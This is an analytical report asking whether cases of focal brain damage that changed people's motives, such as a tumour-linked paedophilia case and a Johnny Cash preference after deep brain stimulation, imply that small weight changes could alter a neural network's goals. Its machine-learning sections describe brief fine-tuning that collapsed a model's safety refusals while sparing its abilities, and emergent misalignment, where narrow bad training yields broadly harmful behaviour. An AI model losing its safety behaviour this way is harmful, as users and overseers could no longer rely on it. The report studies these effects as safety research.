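# What sudden changes of motive after focal brain damage imply about small weight changes in neural networks

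## The inference from brain damage to artificial goals

CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior* describes a 40-year-old Virginia schoolteacher who collected child pornography and made sexual advances to his stepdaughter while an egg-sized tumour pressed on his right frontal lobe. The behaviour faded after surgeons removed the tumour. Neurologists have described other adults who developed new urges or tastes after a tumour, an operation or electrical stimulation in one part of the brain, while their intellect stayed largely intact. Some people see such cases as a warning about artificial intelligence (AI). Chatbots run on artificial neural networks, which are large webs of simple arithmetic units partly inspired by the brain. If a small injury can change what a person wants without making them less clever, perhaps a small change inside a network can change an AI system's goals without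 making it less capable.

The forum post *Human Minds are Fragile* makes the biological half of this case. It argues that very little physical change is enough to transform a person's behaviour and moral intuitions. Its target is a family of proposals for giving an AI human values by simulating a human mind, since a slightly faulty simulation might have badly faulty values. Carried over to artificial networks themselves, the reasoning has four steps:

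1. Focal perturbations (damage, pressure or stimulation confined to one part of the brain) have changed adults' motives and spared their intellect.
2. So a person's motives depend on a small part of the brain, and intellect depends mostly on other parts.
3. Artificial networks are like brains in the relevant respects.
4. So a small change to a network's weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts, could alter its goals and spare its abilities.

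In this argument, a motive is a lasting tendency to seek or avoid something, which guides behaviour across situations. A lifelong distaste for crowds counts as a motive, unlike a craving that passes in an hour.

Step 1 rests on clinicians' observations of behaviour, which can change for reasons other than a change of motive. Step 2 goes beyond the evidence even if step 1 is true, because the damaged site might be only a control point, whose activity switches a motive on or off without storing everything the motive involves.

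The inference depends most on step 3, which usually gets the least argument. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) propose that researchers study both brains and artificial networks at three levels, which the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished: what a system computes, what procedure it uses, and which physical parts carry out that procedure. One of their examples is a cash register. Mechanical and electronic registers both add, so they are the same at the first level, but a bent cog and a flipped bit will not produce the same mistakes. Damage acts on the physical parts, so the inference requires brains and networks to be alike at that level, and the fact that people and chatbots both write good English is weak evidence that they are.

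*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) adds random noise to a language model's weights and compares the resulting errors with those of patients who have aphasia (a loss of language after brain damage). It finds agreement on six of eight counts. That is a respectable match for language, but there is a reason to doubt that the likeness extends to motives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the brain as two systems, one that learns from experience, as a neural network does, and one that is mostly hardwired and sets the goals and rewards for that learning. On this view, a finished language model resembles only the learning system. Its rewards were part of the training program, and any trace they left is in the same weights that store everything else. An injury to the brain's goal-setting system might therefore have no counterpart in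 the model.

### Weights, activations and training

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes, for each possible token (a word or piece of a word), the probability that it comes next. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers, and a long series of layers transforms these lists, mostly by multiplying them by numbers called weights. A large model has billions of weights, and they are the same for every text it processes. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from one input to the next and disappear when the computation is over.

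Training sets the weights. In the first phase, the training program has the model predict the next token in existing text, then slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further, usually on a smaller dataset, such as conversations that people have rated for quality. After that, developers normally freeze the weights, and a conversation with a user changes only the activations.

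The difference between a temporary and a stored change is easy to write down. Suppose a layer multiplies incoming activations *z* by a table of weights *W*, so that its output is *Wz*. An experimenter can add a fixed list of numbers *v* to the output and get *Wz + v*. Researchers call *v* a steering vector, and its effect on the computation lasts only as long as someone keeps adding it. Or the experimenter can change the weights themselves by an amount Δ*W*, and get

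(*W* + Δ*W*)*z* = *Wz* + Δ*Wz*.

The extra term is present in every later conversation until someone restores the old weights. *v* is more like electrical stimulation, while Δ*W* is more like a surgeon's cut.

A stored weight change may do much the same thing as a steering vector, except that it stays in place. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) fine-tuned 18 language models by a common lightweight method. They split the term this added, Δ*Wz*, into its average over all inputs and a remainder that varies with the input. The average is a fixed vector, like a steering vector. Used alone, it kept about 85% of the gain from fine-tuning on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, and about 86% on nine behaviours, which included answering in a given persona.

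Hardware faults divide in the same way. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) simulates them by flipping bits either in activations just after the model computes them or in weights just before the model uses them. A brief disturbance to an activation can still do harm, since a wrong token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the rest of its answer. The error does not carry over into a new conversation.

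### Three conclusions of different strength

In step 4, the statement that a small weight change *could* alter a network's goals and spare its abilities could mean three different things. Let *S* be the set of small weight changes that would have this effect on a given network. The existence claim is that *S* has at least one member. The training claim is that ordinary training has a fair chance of producing a change in *S*. The accident claim is that random noise, such as a hardware fault, has a fair chance of producing one.

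These claims differ because a random change to a network's weights is almost at right angles to any direction fixed in advance. If the network has *d* weights, the cosine of the angle between the two is typically about 1/√*d*, or roughly 1 in 84,000 for a model with seven billion weights. A deliberate search may therefore quickly find a change that random noise would almost never produce, unless *S* is very large.

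One good example would establish the existence claim, if tests before and after the change covered both the model's abilities and its behaviour in many unrelated situations. Some published results come close. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, for ten steps on a dataset of harmful requests. The model learned to open its answers with words of agreement, and its refusals collapsed, while its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. But a model that no longer refuses has not obviously acquired a goal. A stronger candidate is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) traces this behaviour to a structure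 already present in the model.

An example is not enough to support the training claim, because the claim is about a rate. Supporting it would require a sample of developers' everyday fine-tuning runs, the same tests before and after each run, and some comparison runs on neutral text. The existing evidence is suggestive but mixed. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a single pass over Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, made a safety-trained model give harmful responses markedly more often. But they also examined an official further-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, whose new data resembled the old, and found that moving the weights toward that version preserved safety about as well as moving them in a random direction. The data seem to matter a good deal, and a handful of runs is too few to estimate a rate.

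To test the accident claim, researchers would instead need to corrupt a model's weights at random many times and count how often its motives change while its abilities survive. The available studies mostly count broken abilities. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the weights of several models at rates from one in a trillion to one in ten thousand, and tested the models on mathematics and programming problems. In mathematics, low error rates produced fluent answers with faulty reasoning. Higher rates produced mixed languages and unfinished answers, and still higher rates produced strings of nonsense. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, describes a random change, equal in size to a real post-training change, that cut a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from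 60% to 5%. These results fit a commenter's remark under *Human Minds are Fragile* that a computer also malfunctions if someone corrupts its memory at random.

Weaker noise usually has no effect. Chen and colleagues conclude with 99% confidence that, at one fixed noise level, more than 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful requests unchanged.

There is some evidence for the accident claim. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. In the large models, a substantial share of the noisy copies improved at some particular task, and the copies tended to be specialists, better at one thing and worse at others. If noise can produce a specialist in arithmetic, it might also produce a specialist in something harmful. But in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*,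 Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) got equal or larger gains on most reasoning tasks without changing the weights. They added a random bias to the model's output scores, then selected and voted among the answers. The gains therefore do not require many specialists near the original weights. Even if those specialists exist, they give the accident claim very little direct support, because skill at a task is not a motive.

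### What can pass for a changed goal

The collapse of refusals in Qwen2.5-7B raises a problem that the clinical cases share. Four different changes can produce the same new behaviour.

A person may acquire a new motive, as when a man who never cared for plants becomes a keen gardener at fifty. An existing motive may grow stronger. Someone who always liked sweets, for example, may eat many more of them after giving up smoking. Restraint may fail, as when a dinner guest who has thought for years that his host cannot cook says so after his third glass of wine. Or a belief may change while every motive stays the same. A commuter who has always taken the train may start to drive because she has heard, wrongly, that the line is closed, but she still wants to get to work on time.

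Disinhibition, the loss of restraint over urges, is the most important rival explanation for step 1 because it can make an old urge look like a new one. Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, reviewed 64 published cases of sexual behaviour towards children that followed a neurological disorder. Most of the patients had also committed other impulsive acts, sexual or not, and Joyal concludes that the cases mainly reflect general impulsivity or heightened sexual drive rather than a new sexual interest. In the terms above, these are failed restraint and a stronger existing motive. If he is right, many of the cases that seem to support step 1 do not support it.

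The same four readings apply to software. Suppose a shopping assistant built on a language model begins, after fine-tuning, to recommend the most expensive product in every category. Perhaps it now has a general tendency to raise the seller's revenue, which would also affect the returns policies it drafts. Perhaps it always slightly preferred expensive products and now prefers them more strongly. The fine-tuning may have weakened a learned rule against overselling that had kept such a tendency in check. Or the new data may have associated high prices with durability, in which case the assistant is still serving the customer, but with bad information. Some of these readings are easy to separate. If reviews showing that a cheaper kettle lasts longer are enough to change the recommendation, the problem was probably bad information. Distinguishing a new tendency from an old one that is no longer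 kept in check is harder and requires tests of the model from before the fine-tuning.

### What would count as a goal in a language model

This report has so far used "goal" for networks in the way it uses "motive" for people, and some philosophers doubt that this is justified. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) quotes and criticises a widely discussed definition from MacDermott and colleagues. Under this definition, a system's decisions are directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis "these decisions are optimising for that goal" predicts them well. A mouse that heads for the cheese from any corner of a maze therefore counts as goal-directed, unlike one that wanders at random.

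Rajcic and Søgaard object that the verdict depends on how the observer sets up the problem. The observer must decide whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and whether it would still count as wanting cheese if it wanted cheese only with olives. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

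A more practical difficulty is that a system may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, not because it lacks the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model steer through small grid mazes, and its moves got worse as the mazes grew larger and more cluttered. That result does not suggest that the model's goal of reaching the exit was weaker in larger mazes. They therefore also trained simple classifiers (probes) on the model's activations, and recovered a rough map of the maze with the positions of the model and the exit. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. In one variant, they left a useless key in the maze. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards it. The behaviour alone does not show whether this was a tiny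 motive or a habit from texts in which keys open doors.

Philosophical accounts of desire fall into two traditions. Interpretationists hold that a system has desires if its behaviour is complex and stable enough that desires are the best explanation of it. Representationalists also require internal states that represent what the system wants and help cause its behaviour in the right way. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) applies both accounts to language models and leaves open whether they have desires. Models that work as coding agents provide some evidence that they do, since they break a large task into parts, test their work and revise the plan when it fails. But the user's prompt supplies the objective, each session starts without memory of the last, and slightly rewording a question can change the behaviour a great deal. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this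 instability as potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have desires. One reply they consider is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own short-lived desires.

That reply would justify the word "goal", but it would not support the inference from brain damage, which concerns tendencies that the weights carry into every conversation. A goal that is present only when the prompt supplies it is not a motive, however cleverly the model pursues it. To count as a goal in the sense the inference requires, a tendency would have to show up under many different prompts, including ones that do not mention it, and the model would have to find another route when the usual one is blocked. The tendency would also have to remain after testers allow for what the model is able to do. This standard does not resolve Rajcic and Søgaard's objection, since someone still has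 to choose which tendency to test for and how finely to describe it. But the claim in step 4 is comparative, so testers who fix one description and apply the same tests before and after a weight change can find a difference without first settling whether the model wanted anything before the change.

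## What the neurological cases show

Neurologists rarely have tests from before the change, because patients come to them afterwards, sometimes through the police. The doctors must infer what a patient was like before from what he and his family remember. The Virginia schoolteacher's case has this weakness too, but it is stronger than most because his tumour grew back.

### The schoolteacher

The neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow treated the man at the University of Virginia and published his case in the *Archives of Neurology* in 2003; *From Neuroscience to Law* (Pernu and Elzein, 2020) summarises it. He had no record of sexual interest in children. In 2000, according to CBS News, he began to collect sex magazines and visit pornographic websites, and he gave much of his attention to images of children and adolescents. *Putting the Brain On Trial* (Pinto, 2003), a newspaper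 article based on interviews with both neurologists, adds that he solicited prostitutes, which he said he had never done before. After he made advances to his stepdaughter, his wife called the police and a court convicted him of child molestation. Doctors gave him drugs meant to suppress his sex drive, and a judge told him to pass a twelve-step programme for sexual addiction or go to jail. The programme expelled him for propositioning staff and classmates.

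The day before his sentencing, he walked into the hospital with a headache. He was thinking of suicide and said he was afraid he would rape his landlady. Burns recalled some concern that he was faking illness to avoid his court date. But his balance was poor, he could not write or copy drawings normally, and he did not seem to mind that he had urinated on himself. A scan showed that a large tumour had displaced his right orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eye, and distorted an area next to it. After surgeons removed the tumour, his bodily control returned to normal and his urges faded. He completed a second programme and moved back in with his family.

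He had known all along that his behaviour was wrong, so a change in that belief cannot explain what he did. In the case report, he says that "the pleasure principle overrode" his restraint.

The relapse is the most valuable part of the case, but accounts of it vary. Swerdlow told the Associated Press, in a story carried by CBS News, that the tumour partly grew back about a year after the operation and the man started collecting pornography again. His urges subsided again after a second operation. Pinto reports that the headaches returned after seven months and dates the second operation to 2002. The difference in timing matters little, but the kind of pornography does matter. *Law & Neuroscience* (2015), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, describes it as child pornography, whereas Swerdlow's account and Pernu and Elzein's summary mention only pornography. If they are right, a sexual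 compulsion returned with the tumour, but nobody recorded whether an attraction to children did too.

Even so, the sequence is good evidence that the tumour caused the behaviour. Fear of prison or the second programme might explain why the man improved the first time, but neither explains why he relapsed after completing the programme. He also seems to have relapsed before the scan revealed the regrowth, so he was not reacting to the news, although he may have suspected it from the headaches. Pernu and Elzein call the tumour a difference-maker, meaning that without it he would not have acted as he did.

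That still does not tell us whether the tumour created the man's urges or weakened his control over urges he already had. Swerdlow described the damaged area as one that controls impulses. Burns told the Associated Press that the tumour might have released existing urges, but he added, "We just don't know."

### Restraint, drive or a new desire

Joyal drew his 64 cases from 29 publications. Only 26 of the patients have a documented history of earlier sexual interests, and 21 of those had shown no sign of interest in children. At first sight, this suggests that most of the 26 acquired a new desire.

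But the history of the other 38 is unknown. The share with an earlier interest could be anywhere from 5 in 64 (8%), if none of the 38 had one, to 43 in 64 (67%), if all of them did. A record of "no earlier interest" also depends on how hard someone looked. *Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances* (Mendez, Chow and colleagues, 2000) describes two professional men in their sixties, both with brain disease, who had recently begun to approach or molest children. One denied any sexual interest in children and the other denied any sexual intent. Until they interviewed the men's families in detail, the doctors had not heard that each man had reportedly molested his own son at least 30 years before.

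Even if a patient had shown no sexual interest in children before the damage, this would not establish that the object of desire (the kind of person desired) had changed. In the model of sexual arousal that Joyal uses, inhibition keeps arousal from starting at idle moments, lowers the appeal of unsuitable people, and stops a person from acting on the arousal that remains. If inhibition no longer lowers the appeal of unsuitable people, a man may respond to almost anyone, including children, without having acquired a particular desire for children. The schoolteacher's behaviour fits this explanation quite well, since he also propositioned nurses, staff and classmates.

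The loss of restraint often extends far beyond sexual behavior. One of the two men whom Mendez and colleagues describe, a former college professor with dementia, took other people's food, ate from the garbage and at one point had 28 umbrellas that belonged to others. If general disinhibition explains this behavior, it would be odd to attribute his approaches to children to a separate new motive that appeared at about the same time.

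Joyal acknowledges that his account does not easily explain why all but one of the 64 patients were men. If a general loss of restraint were enough, women with similar damage should behave the same way, but they almost never do. He suggests that hormones or damage to deeper structures may make the difference. A hidden predisposition would also explain the imbalance, since paedophilia without brain disease is much more common in men. The case reports are not detailed enough to decide between these explanations, because many omit non-sexual impulsive behaviour and few describe the patient's fantasies. Psychiatrists can diagnose paedophilic disorder from behaviour alone, so a doctor may never ask what the patient wanted.

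Some neurologists think that certain lesions change the object of sexual desire. Joyal cites a classification by Mendez and Shapira (2011), in which damage to the underside of the frontal lobes causes disinhibition, damage to some deeper structures heightens sex drive, and damage to the amygdala, in the temporal lobe, can alter sexual interest itself. Animal experiments lend this some support. Monkeys that have lost the front of both temporal lobes become hypersexual, sometimes with inappropriate partners, and also put many kinds of objects in their mouths. Mendez and colleagues write that the human form of this syndrome can include a change in sexual preference, though they believe that their two patients had a latent interest which a stronger sex drive exposed. The monkeys' behaviour is ambiguous too, since they may mouth objects because they no longer distinguish food from other things,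 not because they have acquired new tastes.

The hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that helps regulate sexual behaviour, is the other candidate. *An unusual case of acquired pedophilic behavior following compression of orbitofrontal cortex* (Sartori, Scarpazza and Codognotto, 2016) describes a respected 64-year-old paediatrician with no known history of abnormal sexual behaviour. A witness caught him abusing a girl in a kindergarten doctor's office, where he had left the door wide open. Over the previous two years he had become irritable and had begun stealing postcards from museum shops. He had a chordoma, a slow-growing tumour that starts in bone, and it was pressing on both his hypothalamus and his orbitofrontal cortex. After surgeons removed it, the urges and all his other symptoms receded.

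Sartori and colleagues propose that pressure on the hypothalamus changed the object of his desire, that pressure on the orbitofrontal cortex removed his restraint, and that neither alone would have led to the abuse. This may be right, but the tumour pressed on both areas and the operation relieved both at the same time, so we cannot separate the two effects in this case. Other cases suggest that damage to both areas is not always necessary. The schoolteacher's doctors reported no damage to the hypothalamus. Joyal's table includes a 50-year-old man with a tumour in the hypothalamus, and no reported frontal damage, who propositioned children in his neighbourhood.

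*Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* (Scarpazza, Finos and colleagues, 2021) gives another reason not to assume that the patient had hidden urges all along. It suggests that the behaviour appears when impulse control and social understanding, which includes knowing right from wrong, fail together. But four of the 19 patients in its own table, including the schoolteacher, had intact moral judgement.

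Expert opinion has become more cautious about the role of the hypothalamus. *Acquired Pedophilia* (Scarpazza, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reports how 13 specialists who had published cases of the disorder voted on a series of statements. Only seven agreed that any lesion affecting the hypothalamus could cause the disorder. Twelve agreed after the organisers changed the wording to say that such lesions could "contribute" to it. Twelve also agreed that the disorder is never the only symptom of a brain injury.

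That last point weakens step 1 of the inference, which requires a change of motive with the intellect spared. All 19 patients in the 2021 table had a wider loss of impulse control. Nine had impaired moral judgement or social understanding, and several had poor memory or attention. The closest to a clean case in Joyal's table is a 59-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who had a pallidotomy, an operation that destroys a small part of a deep brain structure involved in movement. He did very well on tests of attention and planning, and his impulsiveness was confined to sex. But he was also taking a drug that imitates dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, and other men in the table who took the same kind of drug behaved similarly without any operation.

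Many of the 64 patients had no focal injury. A 1947 paper supplied 24 of these, all men who had survived encephalitis lethargica, an inflammation of the brain. Others had dementia or multiple sclerosis. These cases are relevant to how brain disease affects behaviour, but they cannot show that a change confined to one part of the brain is enough to alter it.

The damage may still have changed the object of a patient's sexual interest, which seems most plausible in the cases involving the hypothalamus. To establish this, a doctor would need a patient whose interest moved to a new kind of person while his sex drive and general restraint stayed the same. None of the cases above meets that description.

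### Mr B. and Johnny Cash

Disinhibition is a much less natural explanation for a case from Amsterdam, because there is no sign that the patient had been suppressing a love of country music. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes "Mr B.", who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years and had not improved enough with drugs and therapy. In December 2006, surgeons placed electrodes on both sides of his brain, aimed at the nucleus accumbens, a small region that responds to rewards and to the expectation of them. A device then sent 185 pulses of current a second through the electrodes.

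His score on a standard scale of obsessive-compulsive symptoms fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild) within six months, during which he also had cognitive behavioural therapy. His anxiety and depression nearly disappeared, and he began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

Mr B. had never been a great music lover. For decades he had liked the Rolling Stones best, followed by the Beatles and songs in Dutch. About half a year after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and found it deeply moving. From then on he listened almost exclusively to Johnny Cash, and he bought all his CDs and DVDs. He kept this up for years without tiring of it. But whenever the batteries ran down or the device went off by accident, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites.

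This preference counts as a motive in the sense used here, though a modest one. It lasted for years, influenced what he bought as well as what he played, and did not depend on his mood, since he said there was a Cash song for every emotion.

Mantione and colleagues suggest that the stimulation may have acted directly on the nucleus accumbens, or may have changed how that region works with the frontal cortex when a person listens to rhythm and tone. They reject the idea that Mr B. had simply swapped one obsession for another, because people usually act on compulsions to relieve anxiety, and he felt no anxiety before he listened and no discomfort when he couldn't.

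The case report leaves open the possibility that greater confidence caused Mr B.'s new taste for Johnny Cash. He walked up and down the room while the songs played and felt like the hero of a film. He said that Cash seemed to go together with the stimulation. A man who suddenly feels bold after 46 years of illness may well look for music that suits the feeling. On this account, the stimulation changed his taste only by relieving his illness. The timing fits, since he discovered Cash at about the time his symptoms were mildest.

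The best evidence in the report is that he went back to the Rolling Stones when the batteries ran flat. This makes it unlikely that he had merely come across a singer he liked. It is less useful for deciding whether the stimulation changed his taste directly or by raising his confidence. If his confidence also ebbed when the current stopped, he would have gone back in either case.

The report also does not give the number of times the device failed, how long each failure lasted, or a log of what Mr B. played. It describes no blinded test, though one would have been fairly simple. One doctor could have switched the current on or off without telling Mr B., while a colleague who did not know the setting recorded which songs he chose. Mr B. might have guessed the setting from his anxiety, but the test would still have been much better evidence than recollection. The report also contains no tests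 of memory or reasoning, so it cannot show that his abilities stayed the same.

The timing suggests that the stimulation acted on a control point. The device had been running for months before the radio played "Ring of Fire", so the current can hardly have carried any information about Johnny Cash. Mr B. learned the songs by listening, and the stimulation seems to have affected how much they appealed to him. His old tastes had also persisted through years of disuse, since they returned as soon as the current failed. The change lasted only while the device was on, much as a steering vector affects a model only while it is being added.

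### The patients without a case report

A surgeon has little reason to publish a case in which the patient still likes the same people and music after the operation. If one in a thousand patients with a tumour in a certain area developed a strange new urge, only that patient would appear in the journals. A reader who knew only the journals might then conclude that such tumours usually have this effect.

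Nobody seems to know how often focal brain damage causes sudden changes of motive. Patrick Kelly, who chaired the neurosurgery department at New York University Medical Center, told the Associated Press that he had never seen a tumour turn someone into a paedophile. Even an increase in sex drive, a much less specific change, is uncommon. Mendez and colleagues cite a 1961 study that found increased sex drive in 8.3% of patients with a stroke on the right side of the brain and 4.4% of those with a stroke on the left.

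Journals also favour cases in which the behaviour seems out of character. *Sexual assault by a gynecologist with two frontal lobe meningiomas* (Occhipinti, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a respected doctor in his seventies whom a patient accused of sexual violence. Months later, he began to show signs of cognitive decline, and a scan revealed two tumours. His reputation, like those of the paediatrician and the schoolteacher, made the accusation startling. If a man with a long record of sexual offences developed the same tumours, his doctors would have less reason to suspect them and much less reason to write a paper. This selection probably inflates the figure of 21 patients out of 26 with no earlier sexual interest in children.

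Selection can also hide cases. Courts seldom order a thorough neurological examination of people who abuse children, so Scarpazza and colleagues suspect that the disorder is more common than the literature implies. Their panel called for population studies, which could find the missing offenders by surveying everyone charged with such offences in a region. To estimate how often a lesion produces the urge, researchers would also have to follow a large group of patients with similar lesions, whatever their behaviour.

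Damage to roughly the same area can also have the opposite effect. Pernu and Elzein describe a man in his early thirties with a history of violence who became docile, sociable and "inappropriately cheerful" after a crossbow injury to the front of his brain. It would be hard to predict from the location of an injury whether someone will become more or less dangerous.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a focal perturbation *can* change behaviour dramatically, and the schoolteacher's is fairly well documented, so selection does little to weaken that claim. But because the cases were selected, they can't be used to estimate how often such changes happen, and they therefore give no support to the training claim or the accident claim about artificial networks.

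### How much tissue was involved

The tumours in the best cases were not small, although *Human Minds are Fragile* emphasises very small physical changes. The schoolteacher's was the size of an egg, and Swerdlow told Pinto that it was "replacing the entire orbitofrontal lobe". A hen's egg has a volume of about 55 cubic centimetres and a man's brain about 1,300, so the tumour was equivalent to about 4% of his brain's volume.

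The paediatrician's tumour measured 4 by 3 centimetres. If it was roughly egg-shaped and its third dimension was between 3 and 4 centimetres, its volume was between 19 and 25 cubic centimetres, or nearly 2% of a brain. A tumour can affect more tissue than its own volume, because it can squeeze or displace a good deal of the brain around it and reduce the blood supply to areas it does not touch. Kelly's impression was that even ordinary changes, such as apathy or forgetfulness, usually require a tumour about the size of an orange. An orange 7 centimetres across has a volume of about 180 cubic centimetres, or 14% of a brain.

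The evidence that a tumour mattered is weaker in the famous case of Charles Whitman, whose tumour was smaller. In 1966 Whitman killed his mother and his wife and then shot dead fourteen people from a tower at the University of Texas. He had left a note asking for an autopsy because he could not understand his own behaviour, and the doctor who performed it found a tumour the size of a pecan. According to Pernu and Elzein, the doctor thought the tumour was unlikely to explain Whitman's behaviour, and a committee of 32 experts reached no firm conclusion. The tumour was found only after his death, so nobody could test whether removing it would have changed him.

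Mr B.'s case involves by far the least tissue. Mantione and colleagues give the position of the electrodes to the millimetre, but not the volume of brain that the current reached. Assuming it spread 3 to 5 millimetres in every direction from one point on each side, it reached between 0.2 and 1 cubic centimetre in total, less than a tenth of one per cent of a brain. The change was therefore small in the sense the inference needs, at least where it was applied. But the nucleus accumbens is connected to much of the frontal cortex, and the stimulation may have altered activity in all of it. The lesions have the same problem, since Scarpazza and colleagues found that nearly all the scattered injuries in their 19 cases were in areas connected to a single network.

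## What damage can reveal about function

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca linked a loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe. Neurologists have reasoned in much the same way ever since, using the effects of damage to a part of the brain to infer that part's function. If a patient with damage in area A can no longer perform function F, while patients with damage elsewhere still can, neurologists infer that F depends on A and that the patient's remaining abilities do not. This method, called lesion-deficit inference, has a great advantage over scans of healthy people, which can show that A is active during F but not that F requires A.

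Step 2 of the inference from brain damage to artificial goals applies this reasoning to motives and intellect. The step can fail even if the injury did cause the change. For example, cutting a car's fuel line stops the car, although the fuel line does not turn the wheels.

### Drive and restraint

Suppose a person performs a certain act whenever the drive to do it, *D*, is greater than the restraint against it, *R*. If *D* = 3 and *R* = 5, the person doesn't act. If an injury then reduces *R* to 0, the person acts, although *D* is still 3 and no desire has appeared or grown. Someone who could observe only the act would see the same thing if *R* had stayed at 5 and *D* had risen to 6.

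A patient's other urges can help show whether brain damage weakened a restraint or strengthened a drive. Suppose a single restraint of 5 holds back three urges, with drives of 2, 3 and 4. If the restraint disappears, the patient acts on all three urges, but if one drive rises to 6, the patient acts only on that one. Many of the patients with acquired paedophilia were impulsive in other ways too, which fits a loss of restraint better than an increase in one drive.

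The test works in only one direction, because a partial loss of general restraint can look like a single new desire. If the injury weakens the restraint from 5 to 3.5, the urge with a drive of 4 appears and the other two stay hidden. To rule this out, a doctor would have to measure the drive separately, for example by testing how hard the patient will work for something that nobody forbids. That would be fairly easy for a taste in music but difficult for an urge to commit a crime.

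### When either part will do

An injury can also have no visible effect even though the injured part matters. Suppose a behaviour occurs as long as at least one of two units works. Removing both units stops the behaviour, but removing either one alone changes nothing. A researcher who tests each unit by removing it alone might therefore wrongly conclude that neither contributes to the behaviour.

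Game theory offers a fairer way to assign credit. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, treat brain regions as players in a team and use the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing a team's winnings. Let *v*(*S*) be the performance of the system when only the units in the set *S* work. Start with no working units, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much each one improves performance when it arrives. The Shapley value of unit *i* is its average improvement over all *n*! possible orders:

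γ*ᵢ* = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over the orders and *S* is the set of units that arrive before *i*. In the example, *v* is 0 with no working units and 1 otherwise.

| Order of arrival | Unit 1 adds | Unit 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, then 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Each unit gets a credit of one half, although removing either one alone changes nothing.

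The Shapley value does not show how the units work together. Each unit gets one half whether either is enough for the behaviour or both are needed, although removing one unit stops the behaviour only when both are needed. The researcher can distinguish the two cases by calculating *v*(both) − *v*(1 alone) − *v*(2 alone) + *v*(neither), which is −1 if either unit is enough and +1 if both are needed. In the earlier example, the drive has a Shapley value of +½ and the restraint −½, which correctly shows that the drive promotes the act and the restraint prevents it.

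The full calculation is difficult because it requires the performance for every combination of working and damaged parts, and *n* parts have 2*ⁿ* combinations. Zavaglia and colleagues had 148 stroke patients and divided each side of the brain into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations per side. They had fewer than 80 patterns of damage for each side, so they trained a statistical model to predict the performance for the rest. They also analysed the two sides separately, because none of the strokes had damaged both. They therefore could not tell whether a region on the left can stand in for its partner on the right, which is a likely backup.

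It is risky to infer from a patient's good test scores that the damaged area plays no part in intellect, because another area may perform the same function.

### Effects at a distance and recovery

An injury can also impair a healthy area of the brain by depriving it of its normal input from the damaged area, an effect neurologists call diaschisis. A doctor who attributes the whole deficit to the damaged tissue will then wrongly conclude that this tissue performed functions that the healthy area performed.

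The Sprague effect, which Zavaglia and colleagues cite, shows how a single injury can mislead researchers about function. Damage to the visual cortex on one side of an animal's brain impairs its vision, but a second injury, to the superior colliculus (a midbrain structure that helps direct the gaze) on the opposite side, can partly restore it. If the impairment came only from losing what the visual cortex did, the second injury should not have helped. The usual explanation is that the first injury upset a balance between the two sides, so the healthy colliculus on the opposite side suppressed its partner and caused part of the impairment.

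Many patients also recover some of what they lost. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023) discusses the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, who saw such recovery as a reason to think that a function can draw on an extended network. If so, damage to one part of the network can disrupt the function even though the function is not located there. Recovery also means that results depend on when the patient is tested. In the first week, swelling and diaschisis may make the lost tissue's role look larger than it was, while a year later other areas may have taken over that role. Tumours complicate interpretation further because many grow slowly enough for the brain to adapt as they grow.

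### Comparing two patients

A single dissociation occurs when an injury impairs one function and spares another. The cases behind step 1 are of this kind, since the patients' behaviour changed and their intellect was largely intact. But one function may simply be easier to disturb, or its disturbance easier to notice. After a sleepless night, a chess player may lose at chess but not at noughts and crosses, and this does not mean that she has a separate faculty for each game. Similarly, a man's family will notice if he starts to proposition strangers, but may well not notice if he loses ten points of IQ.

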